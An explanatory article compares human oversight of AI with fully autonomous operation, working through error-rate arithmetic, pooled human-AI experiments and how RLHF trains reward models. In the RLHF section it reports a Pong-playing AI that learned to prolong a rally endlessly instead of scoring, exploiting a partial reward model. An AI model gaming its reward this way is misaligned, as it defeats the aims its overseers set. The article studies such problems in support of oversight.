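# Human feedback compared with fully autonomous AI on accuracy, accountability, fairness and trust

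## What human feedback is and what it is compared with

Human feedback is any human judgment that changes what an AI system learns, decides or does. People give it during training, while the system is working on a task, before a decision takes effect, or afterwards. The alternative is fully autonomous operation, in which the AI's output takes effect with no human judgment on the individual case. Lawmakers, companies and researchers often recommend human involvement, saying it makes AI more accurate, fair, transparent, accountable and trustworthy. Whether it does depends on the stage at which people are involved and what their involvement is compared with, and studies differ considerably on both.

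### Four points of entry

Suppose a self-employed carpenter asks a bank for a €20,000 loan. A model estimates how likely she is to default, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

Human judgment enters a loan model before it assesses any applicant, when developers train it on labeled files from past loans. Some labels record what happened, such as whether the borrower repaid. Others record what a loan officer thought, such as a note that an application looked suspicious, and a model trained on those notes learns the officers' habits along with their expertise. With systems that write text, people instead compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer.

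A person can also steer the system during the task. If the bank uses an AI agent (software that carries out a job in several steps) to gather the carpenter's documents, an officer may notice it requesting payslips, which the carpenter does not have, and tell it to use her tax returns instead.

In human review, a person examines the AI's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. If a bank officer approves an applicant the model refused, that decision is an override. Reviewing every file takes time, so the bank may prefer deferral, where a rule determines which cases the AI decides and which it passes to a person. For example, the bank might send officers only the applicants whose estimated risk is close to the approval threshold.

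Finally, the carpenter can appeal after the refusal has taken effect. A person who hears her case can reverse the decision, and if the bank adds the corrected file to its training data, the appeal also changes later decisions.

All of this is called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes it as people providing feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data, and attributes the confusion over the term to the mixing of three traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is someone who authorises an attack, and in machine learning, someone whose input trains the model.

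### In the loop and on the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer definition, based on cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default and she can stop or change it.

A loan officer is in the loop if no loan goes out until the officer signs, even if signing has become mechanical. The officer is on the loop if the system sends its decisions at midnight unless the officer objects. Older scales of automation treat approval and veto as adjacent levels, which Baum and Laux think hides a difference in kind. The loan example supports their view. If the officer falls ill, a bank that requires approval issues no decisions, while a bank that relies on a veto issues all of them unchecked.

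People on the loop also differ in when they can act. An officer watching decisions as they arrive can stop the system from refusing the carpenter. An auditor who reads the logs every Friday can only change how the system treats later applicants, and a manager can limit in advance what the system may decide. "In the loop" and "on the loop" describe only people involved while a system is operating, so neither term covers those who labelled the training files.

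### What counts as fully autonomous

A system is fully autonomous if no one exercises judgment on a case before the output takes effect. It can still have been trained on human labels, and a bank that uses one can still hear appeals against the system's decisions. When an experiment reports the performance of "the AI alone", that AI has usually already learned from a great deal of human judgment, and the experiment measures what a further human contribution adds.

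Cases are harder to classify when a person is present but contributes nothing. This can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data-protection authority for EU institutions, concludes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the score. According to Baum and Laux, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

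*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that some data-protection rights apply only to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to claim there is a human in the loop without explaining what that human does. An organisation's own label is therefore poor evidence of whether its system is fully autonomous.

The position paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses "fully autonomous" more narrowly, for systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. These systems are at the top of its five-level scale. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of a program; at the third, it selects tools and their inputs; and at the fourth, it controls how long a multi-step task continues.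 The bank's model, which sends each applicant down one of two paths, is near the bottom of this scale even if no human ever looks at a file. The scale measures how much of the program the model controls, so a simple model can rank low and still make consequential decisions that no human checks.

They argue that risk to people grows as users give up more control. They collected descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and examined how fourteen values fare as autonomy increases. They find that risks to privacy, safety and security rise. The effects on efficiency and assistiveness are mixed, since a more autonomous agent can do more for its user but can also make longer chains of mistakes. They grant that moods, hunger and lack of sleep don't make software inconsistent, but add that the language models underneath many agents are inconsistent for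 other reasons. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help to explain human intelligence and offset human error, and that artificial general intelligence would by its nature be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control even then. Their case against full autonomy is a reasoned list of risks and doesn't measure the same agent with and without supervision. It gives grounds for caution about code-writing agents but little evidence on whether an officer improves a credit model. They also define full autonomy inconsistently. In their text, the agent's code must go beyond preset constraints, but on their scale the agent only has to create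 and run new code, which would include a programming assistant confined to a test environment.

### Five claims that need separate evidence

The belief that human involvement improves AI combines several claims. The claim about accuracy is that fewer decisions turn out wrong. Accountability means that an identified person or body has the duty and ability to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Fairness, in its most measurable sense, concerns disparity, which is a difference between groups in how often a decision or an error affects them. Transparency means that a person affected by a decision, such as a carpenter refused by a bank, can find out the reason for it. People may trust a supervised system more without having good reason to, so the goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability.

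An improvement in accuracy, accountability, fairness or trust can come with a loss in another of the four. If a model assesses 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and errs on 10% of each group, it makes 100 errors. Officers might then review every file, cutting group A's error rate to 6% because they know its circumstances well, but raising group B's to 16% because they misread its circumstances. Total errors would fall to 80, but group B's error rate would be ten percentage points higher than group A's. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) warns of this problem and adds that a human-AI team can gain accuracy while undermining accountability and patients' trust.

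People mean different things when they defend human oversight as fair. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) reviewed the literature for a study of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and found three claims.

The most familiar argument for human feedback is that people correct error and bias. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of police officers who review an AI system's analysis of airline passenger records before anyone stops a traveller. They also list the objections that reviewers may rely on the system, lack time, or know too little to challenge it. The claim is empirical, and counting errors with and without human review would settle it for a given system.

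Another claim is that oversight assigns responsibility. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot pay compensation or fear a penalty, whereas a doctor who confirms a diagnosis can be held responsible for it. Accuracy studies cannot test this claim, because even a doctor who never catches mistakes gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. That may be unfair if the doctor had no real chance of catching the mistake.

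The remaining claim is that people bring empathy and context. A teacher who speaks with a failing student may learn of an undiagnosed learning disability and extend a deadline, where a fixed rule would penalise the student. This helps only if the teacher has information the system lacks and is free to use it. That freedom also lets her treat similar cases differently, so empathy can conflict with fairness in the sense of equal treatment.

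Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly puts these aims into practice. One reason is that it leaves providers to identify oversight measures for settings they may know little about. Their three claims are reasons for wanting oversight rather than findings that it works.

### Three comparisons

A study of accuracy can measure the error rates of the human alone (*H*), the AI alone (*A*), and the two together (*T*). Augmentation means that the two together have a lower error rate than the human alone, or *T* < *H*. Synergy means that their error rate together is lower than either has alone, or *T* < min(*H*, *A*).

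If loan officers misjudge 20 applications in every 100, the model misjudges 10, and officers working with the model misjudge 13, there is augmentation without synergy. A bank that has relied on officers alone would make fewer errors by adding the model, but a bank that already runs the model alone would make more by adding officers. Either bank would draw the wrong conclusion from these results if it looked only at the comparison that applies to the other.

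Most experiments on people working with AI don't measure how the AI performs alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to gather and pool experiments on people working with generative AI. Of its 1,955 results from 420 papers, only 171, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. This is partly because the paper included only experiments that measured the human alone. It also cautions that the few experiments that tested the AI alone may differ systematically from the rest. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone but worse than whichever was better, the human or the AI alone. The same researchers' earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), distinguished augmentation, where the combination beats the human alone, from synergy, where it beats both the human alone and the AI alone, and noted that many studies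 look only for augmentation.

Even a complete comparison needs to describe what the people did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes testing human-only, AI-only and mixed teams on AI research tasks, and observes that a win for the mixed team shows the value of oversight only if the humans were mostly overseeing. If they worked in parallel on separate parts, the result reflects division of labour instead. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) defends testing the AI alone in the case of self-driving cars, but argues that this measures something different from a test of the team.

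Synergy, which Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity, has limits as a goal. They note that it is a relative measure, so a poor reviewer and a poor model can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is still poor. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and attention required, and nobody can compute it until the correct answers are known.

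### Two standards of success

People who ask whether oversight works may be using either of two standards. The first requires the supervised system to make fewer errors than the AI alone (*T* < *A*), and the second requires it to make no more errors than the unaided human (*T* ≤ *H*). The officers above make 13 errors with the model's help, while the model alone makes 10 and the officers alone make 20, so they meet the second standard but not the first. If the officers alone made 5 errors, the model alone 15 and the two together 8, they would meet the first standard but not the second.

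The choice of comparison should depend on what would happen otherwise. If the realistic alternative is to let the AI run unattended, a human overseer has to improve on the AI's decisions to justify being involved on grounds of accuracy. If the alternative is to carry on without AI, the concern is that people working with the AI will make worse decisions than they did before. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, which implies a comparison with the AI alone. That test is demanding because organisations often adopt AI to do better than human experts, then appoint those same experts to oversee it, a situation that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls ironic.

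Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three ways of achieving this, from easiest to hardest. A person may take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, detect and override individual errors, or reach synergy with the AI. An officer employed for emergencies could add nothing to average accuracy in an ordinary month but still reduce harm when the model breaks down. A short experiment on routine cases would miss this benefit.

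### False positives and false negatives

An error rate combines two kinds of mistake that harm different people. A false positive is an alarm raised when there is no problem, and a false negative is a problem that goes unnoticed. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as signal detection, the task of distinguishing real warning signs from noise, so the reviewer can make both kinds of mistake, just as the model can.

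| Who judges what | A positive means | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges the applicant | "She will default": refuse | Refuses someone who would have repaid | Lends to someone who defaults |
| The officer judges the model's output | "The model is wrong": override | Overrides a correct output | Accepts a wrong output |

The officer can miss the model's wrong outputs or override its correct ones, and reducing one mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. An officer who reviews them all catches 40 of the 100 wrong outputs but also overrides 45 (5%) of the 900 correct ones, so the bank ends with 105 errors instead of 100. A more accurate model produces more correct outputs that the officer could wrongly override, so the officer has to override more sparingly.

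If the model approves a borrower who defaults, the bank bears most of the loss, but if it wrongly rejects the carpenter, she does. The bank can see defaults in its accounts, but it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid unless an override or an appeal gets her the loan.

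## When a human check lowers the error rate

A loan officer who reviews an AI model's outputs can add more errors than she removes. Whether human review lowers the error rate depends on how often the AI is right, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct answers she wrongly changes.

### The break-even point

Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer corrects a share *a* of its errors and spoils a share *b* of its correct answers. After her review, the right answers consist of the AI's correct answers that she left alone, *p*(1 − *b*), and the errors that she put right, (1 − *p*)*a*:

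joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The AI alone has an accuracy of *p*, so the reviewer changes accuracy by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*. She improves on the AI only if this difference is above zero, which means that

*a*/*b* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. The left-hand side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to fix a wrong output than to spoil a correct one, which measures how well she tells the two apart. When there are two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan, the condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. When there are more, she may also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged.

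A reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers has an *a*/*b* of 10. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the odds are 9, just below her ratio. In 1,000 cases she fixes 50 of the 100 errors and spoils 45 of the 900 correct answers, which raises accuracy to 90.5%. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the odds are 49. She then fixes 10 of the 20 errors but spoils 49 of the 980 correct answers, and accuracy falls to 94.1%. She breaks even when the AI is right about 91% of the time.

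| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after this reviewer | *a*/*b* needed to break even | Correct answers she can spoil before doing harm, if she fixes half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 49 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 99 | 0.5% |

Accuracy after human review keeps rising as the AI improves, so an organisation that measures only the reviewed results can miss the harm that review does. If a bank replaced a 90% accurate model with a 98% accurate one, its accuracy after review would rise from 90.5% to 94.1%. The bank might credit its officers for the improvement, even though with their review it would make 39 more errors per 1,000 cases than the new model would alone.

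A better AI needs a more discriminating reviewer because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. Even a reviewer who fixed every error of a 98% accurate model would lower its accuracy if she spoiled more than about 2% of its correct answers. *a* and *b* also change with the model. The errors that remain in a better model are probably harder to spot, which lowers *a*. A reviewer who hears that the model has improved may override it less often, which lowers both *a* and *b* and could raise or lower accuracy.

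The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If correcting an error does *V* units of good and spoiling a correct answer does *C* units of harm, review does more good than harm when *a*/*b* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *C*/*V*. The reviewer in the example would improve on a model that is 98% accurate if each correction did more than 4.9 times as much good as each spoiled answer did harm. A radiologist who catches a few missed cancers but causes more unnecessary follow-up scans might meet this weighted condition while lowering accuracy.

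### What a person can add

A reviewer who ignores the AI and decides every case herself lowers the error rate only if she is more accurate than the AI. A less accurate reviewer can still lower it if she overrides the AI only where she has good reason to think it is wrong.

A human reviewer may have information that the AI lacks. A loan officer might learn by telephone that a carpenter applying for a loan has just signed a two-year contract, which appears in none of the documents the model used. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which physical therapists looked at an AI system's analysis of each patient and gave feedback on particular features, which the system then used in its assessment. The therapists alone were less accurate than the AI alone (75% compared with 87%), but with their feedback the system's accuracy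 rose to 93%.

People can also make different mistakes from the AI even when both have the same evidence. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this with an AI that was 73% accurate both at classifying photographs of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. They used the same interface and pool of participants for both tasks. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

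By the override formula, these participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to gain 17 points on the birds, and more if they replaced any correct answers with wrong ones. To lose four points on the hotel reviews, they must have replaced at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors.

Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the review, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits both results, since people who score 55% on a two-way choice are close to guessing and have little basis for deciding when to overrule a more accurate AI. It remains a hypothesis, because the experiments did not vary people's skill while holding the task constant.

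A reviewer may also have a different aim from the one the AI was built for. A credit model predicts repayment, but the bank may also want to support new businesses. An officer who approves a risky start-up for that reason is doing what the bank asked, but if the loan fails, an experiment that scores only repayment will count her decision as an error.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

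A reviewer's independent judgment is of little use if she goes wrong on the same cases as the AI. Error correlation, written *ρ*, measures this overlap. It is 0 if knowing that the AI is wrong reveals nothing about whether the person is wrong, and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. If the person's error rate is *H* and the AI's is *A*, the probability that both are wrong is

*P*(both wrong) = *HA* + *ρ*√(*H*(1 − *H*)*A*(1 − *A*))

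Suppose a person and an AI are each wrong in 200 of 1,000 decisions between two options. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 40 cases, so the person is right in 160 of the 200 cases the AI gets wrong. That number drops to 96 if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and to 32 if the correlation is 0.8. A referee who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would reach 96% accuracy with independent errors, but only 83.2% with a correlation of 0.8.

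Real referees are far from perfect. The person and the AI in this example are equally accurate, so each is right in half of their disagreements, and choosing between them by coin toss would not improve accuracy. To do better, a referee needs some sign of who is right, such as how confident each of them is.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, studied rules that choose an answer using the human's and the AI's judgments and their confidence in them. Their main result is that such a rule can beat the better partner only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold, *ρ* < *ρ*\*. They argue that above the threshold, neither partner has strong evidence in most disagreements, so confidence no longer helps identify the right answer. They also find that the possible gain grows with the difference in the partners' metacognitive sensitivity,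 the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong.

The researchers tested the theory on human and machine classifications of images, pairing 145 people with 20 AI models in 4,000 combinations. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% in accuracy on average over the better partner. The other 1,847 gained 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the pairs below the threshold, weighting the answers by confidence gave 82.3% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for always following the AI.

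The exact threshold is much less certain than the general point. Guo and colleagues give a simple formula for it that holds only when both partners are near chance accuracy. When both partners are right 80% of the time, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1. In the text, they put the threshold at 0.8 for that case and say that higher accuracy makes gains harder to achieve. However, their approximation, that the threshold roughly equals accuracy, implies the opposite. Their result also assumes no discussion between the partners and no outside information, so it doesn't apply to an officer who telephones the applicant.

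In these tests, a formula combined judgments that people had made without seeing the AI's answer. But in human review, the reviewer usually sees the AI's answer first and may be drawn towards it, which makes her errors more like the AI's.

When a person and a model use the same information, the person can also mistake the model's agreement for new evidence. Suppose a loan officer thinks default and repayment are equally likely, then sees a missed payment that raises the odds of default to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The model also predicts default, using the same missed payment. If she counts its prediction as new evidence and triples the odds again, she reaches 9 to 1, or 90%, even though she has learned nothing new.

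Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built this double counting into a model of when AI advice helps, according to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026). The model also accounts for people trusting the AI too much or too little. In a test with questions on physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas, adjusting people's trust raised joint performance by 2.6 percentage points. The gain was larger with more capable AI, but participants tended to underuse its help where it could have improved their answers. Double counting and excessive distrust therefore need opposite corrections, and telling people to be more sceptical of AI would address only the double counting.

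### What the pooled experiments found

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues provides the broadest direct evidence on whether adding a person improves on an AI working alone. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 results.

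The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 percentage points. A positive *g* means that the human and AI together did better than whatever they were compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

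| Human and AI together, compared with | All 370 results | AI better alone (249) | Human better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |

On average, then, there was augmentation but no synergy. The comparison with the AI alone, in the paper's supplement, bears most directly on whether human involvement beats autonomous operation. The average effect was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true effect could be zero. That average combines large gains from adding a person where people were better than the AI with clear losses where the AI was better, which is when organisations are most likely to consider running it unattended.

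Individual results varied widely around these averages. Among the 315 results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat the AI alone in 165 (52.4%) and beat both the human and the AI in 140 (44.4%). Guo and colleagues cite the same review for a success rate of 30%, which these counts do not support.

Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was negative (*g* = −0.27) when people chose between set options or estimated a number, and positive (*g* = 0.19) when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain in creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Compared with the AI alone, adding people improved performance a lot in creative tasks (*g* = 1.07) but not clearly in decisions (*g* = 0.22). People lowered performance most when the task was to estimate a number (*g* =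 −0.77), though this comes from just 24 results.

Whether a human check improves creative work can depend on what the result is compared with. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, AI-written summaries that people had edited scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's unedited summaries and 5.8 for summaries that people wrote from scratch.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average. Berger, Herzog and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and suggest that a lack of feedback may explain this. Reviewers need to find out whether the AI was right to learn when to override it, but only 10 of the 74 studies told participants how their decisions had turned out, according to wissen.de's report *Max-Planck-Institut*.

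When participants received both explanations and the correct answers, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone. When participants received explanations without the answers, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. Learning the correct answers may have taught people which explanations to believe, so that they fixed more errors for each correct answer they changed to a wrong one. However, no study compared people who learned the answers with people who didn't within the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

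The 2024 review has other limits. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so it provides little evidence about other arrangements, such as sending people only some of the cases. Its benchmark was the higher of two measured scores, which biases the test slightly against synergy because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments predate frontier language models and often used simple classifiers. They also note that the results vary enormously, with about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflecting something other than sampling error. An average over such different experiments is a poor guide to what would happen at any particular bank or hospital.

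The age of the evidence is less of a problem for *AutoAnalysis*, the review of generative AI that Vaccaro and colleagues published in October 2026. Its AI agents selected 420 papers from 15,495 records, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI from a different model family audited further samples and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. This second AI found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked. The researchers describe their own checks as a sanity check and call for larger independent audits.

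The results resembled those of 2024. The combination did better than the human alone (*g* = 0.53, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Even with more capable AI, it still did worse on average than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 54 of the 451 experiments had measured the AI alone, and leaving out eight outliers reduced the shortfall to *g* = −0.20.

The researchers list a direct comparison with the AI alone as a secondary outcome but report no estimate for it. The synergy result suggests a rough lower limit of about −0.35, because the better partner is by definition at least as good as the AI. The result against the AI alone could also be positive, as it was in 2024. That is less likely for decision tasks. The AI alone clearly outperformed people on them, so a shortfall against the better partner was usually a shortfall against the AI.

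*AutoAnalysis* also found that both augmentation and synergy were greater when the human and the AI did different parts of the work. Unlike the 2024 review, it found more augmentation when the AI explained its output. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the findings as ideas for future experiments.

Both reviews measured more than errors. "Performance" in *AutoAnalysis* includes speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and the 2024 review also allowed measures such as completion time. Having a person check an AI's answer always takes longer than using the AI alone, so an experiment that scored speed would record a loss even if the person caught every error. The pooled figures therefore don't show how much the error rate changed.

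### Recent tests against the AI alone

Forecasting provides a recent example of people making an AI less accurate. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at three American universities had forecasters compare pairs drawn from 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and predict which in each pair would raise more money. All the projects launched after the AI models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. The ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual order, where 1 would be perfect. The human forecasters, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

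Combining the human forecasts with the AI's produced less accurate forecasts than using the AI's alone. Felipe Csaszar, the lead author, calls this the "Augmentation Trap" and attributes it to noise and inconsistency in human judgment. The result depends on how much weight the human forecasts received, since with little enough weight the combination would have roughly matched the AI. The experiment also used only 30 projects from a single site, so it provides little evidence about investors who can meet the founders.

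Checking scientific research has produced the opposite result. *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team*, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared teams trying to reproduce published research findings. Teams led by an AI working largely alone reproduced 37% of the findings and missed more errors than the other teams. Human teams did substantially better, with or without AI assistance. The assistance gave them no measurable advantage, and teams that used AI were worse at detecting major errors. The researchers caution that 37% is probably a lower bound on what AI can do.

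Synergy did appear in a stock-ordering experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In a classroom, 69 participants played a game in which they managed the stock of a single product. Each period, they chose how many units to order, earned a margin on every sale and paid to store unsold units. Deliveries could arrive late or never. A standard ordering algorithm recommended a quantity, and in some rounds a language model reviewed that recommendation and proposed its own, with reasons. Each participant was meant to play three rounds, with a different division of authority in each, but some did not finish. The score is a standardised measure of profit.

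| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| The language model, using the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person, using the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A person, using both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| The language model, with written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

In Baek and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the language model's advice and made the final decision scored higher than the language model alone and higher than people without that advice. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and both differences were statistically significant. The "human alone" group still had the algorithm's help, so the experiment doesn't measure unaided people, but this doesn't affect the comparison with the language model alone.

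An average gain like this can arise without anyone benefiting from the combination. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, the group could outscore both the average person and the AI, even though nobody did better than they could have done alone or by following the AI. To test for this, the researchers compared the full spread of scores. Suppose 80% of people would score at most 0.5 using the better of those two options, but only 40% of those working with the AI scored that low. At least 40% of people must then have gained from the combination. By this reasoning, at least 30% to 60% of participants in the experiment gained, depending on the round. The average individual gain was clearly above zero in only one of the three rounds, so the benefit was far from uniform.

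The participants' changes to the AI's orders suggest where the gain came from. In one round, some deliveries never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on its way. The language model sometimes failed to detect this, and participants responded by ordering more than it recommended. In another round, for a blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. They also tended to change its recommendations just after sudden jumps in demand. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the language model used the same kind of reasoning but made partly different mistakes. When the correlation between their errors is low, a human check has room to improve the result.

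The gain depended on people controlling each order. When the language model placed the orders and participants could only send it guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the model scored alone. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model, or more frequent and structured guidance, might narrow the gap or reverse it.

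## Human judgments as training data

A human judgment used in training can affect every later output, whereas a loan officer who overrides a model changes only one decision. The best-known way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals and values. Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs, then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Human labels should be judged by whether the AI does better than it would have without them or with labels from another AI.

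### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a bank wants a language model to write letters explaining its loan refusals. The model drafts two letters about the same refusal, and a labeller picks the better one. Labellers compare letters instead of scoring them because people's comparisons are more consistent than their scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues found in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017).

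The reward model takes a request and an output and returns a number, *r*. Developers usually fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

*P*(A preferred to B) = *σ*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The logistic function, *σ*, turns any number into a probability. Two letters with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance that a person prefers A is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so rewards of 103 and 102 give the same prediction as rewards of 3 and 2. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the amount added can differ from one request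 to another, so a reward of 0.8 has no fixed meaning.

Developers fit the reward model by giving it a penalty of −ln *σ*(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>) for each comparison. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the labeller's chosen letter 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores that letter 1 point below. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over thousands of comparisons.

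The language model then writes new letters, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring letters more likely. No person reads these letters. The reward model learned from a limited range of writing, and its scores become less reliable as the language model moves away from that range. Developers therefore usually train the language model to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting:

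*r* − *β* ln(*π*<sub>new</sub> / *π*<sub>old</sub>)

Here *π*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the language model now gives a letter, and *π*<sub>old</sub> is the probability it gave that letter before this stage of training. A larger *β* keeps the new probabilities closer to the old ones.

### Aims that people recognise but cannot specify

A bank can compute whether a borrower repaid, but it would struggle to write a formula for whether a letter is clear and considerate. Christiano and colleagues say it would be similarly hard to write one for a robot scrambling an egg. They used people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours on a whole task.

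The researchers began with tasks that already had an automatic score and hid the score from the AI, which let them compare human labels with error-free labels computed from the score. On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked almost as well as training on the score itself, and human labels were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as the computed ones. Human labels did better in a few cases. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, so the AI learned more from their labels than from the score, which it rarely managed to earn. In the game Qbert, an AI trained on 5,500 human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, so chance could explain some of these differences.

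Human labels therefore had no general advantage where a good automatic score existed, but they were useful for goals that had none. The researchers used 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They did not test a hand-written objective for the same trick.

The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an AI playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the aim, and the researchers had collected the labels before the AI began playing this way.

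OpenAI applied the method to a broad range of written requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 first learned from human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. A final stage of reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

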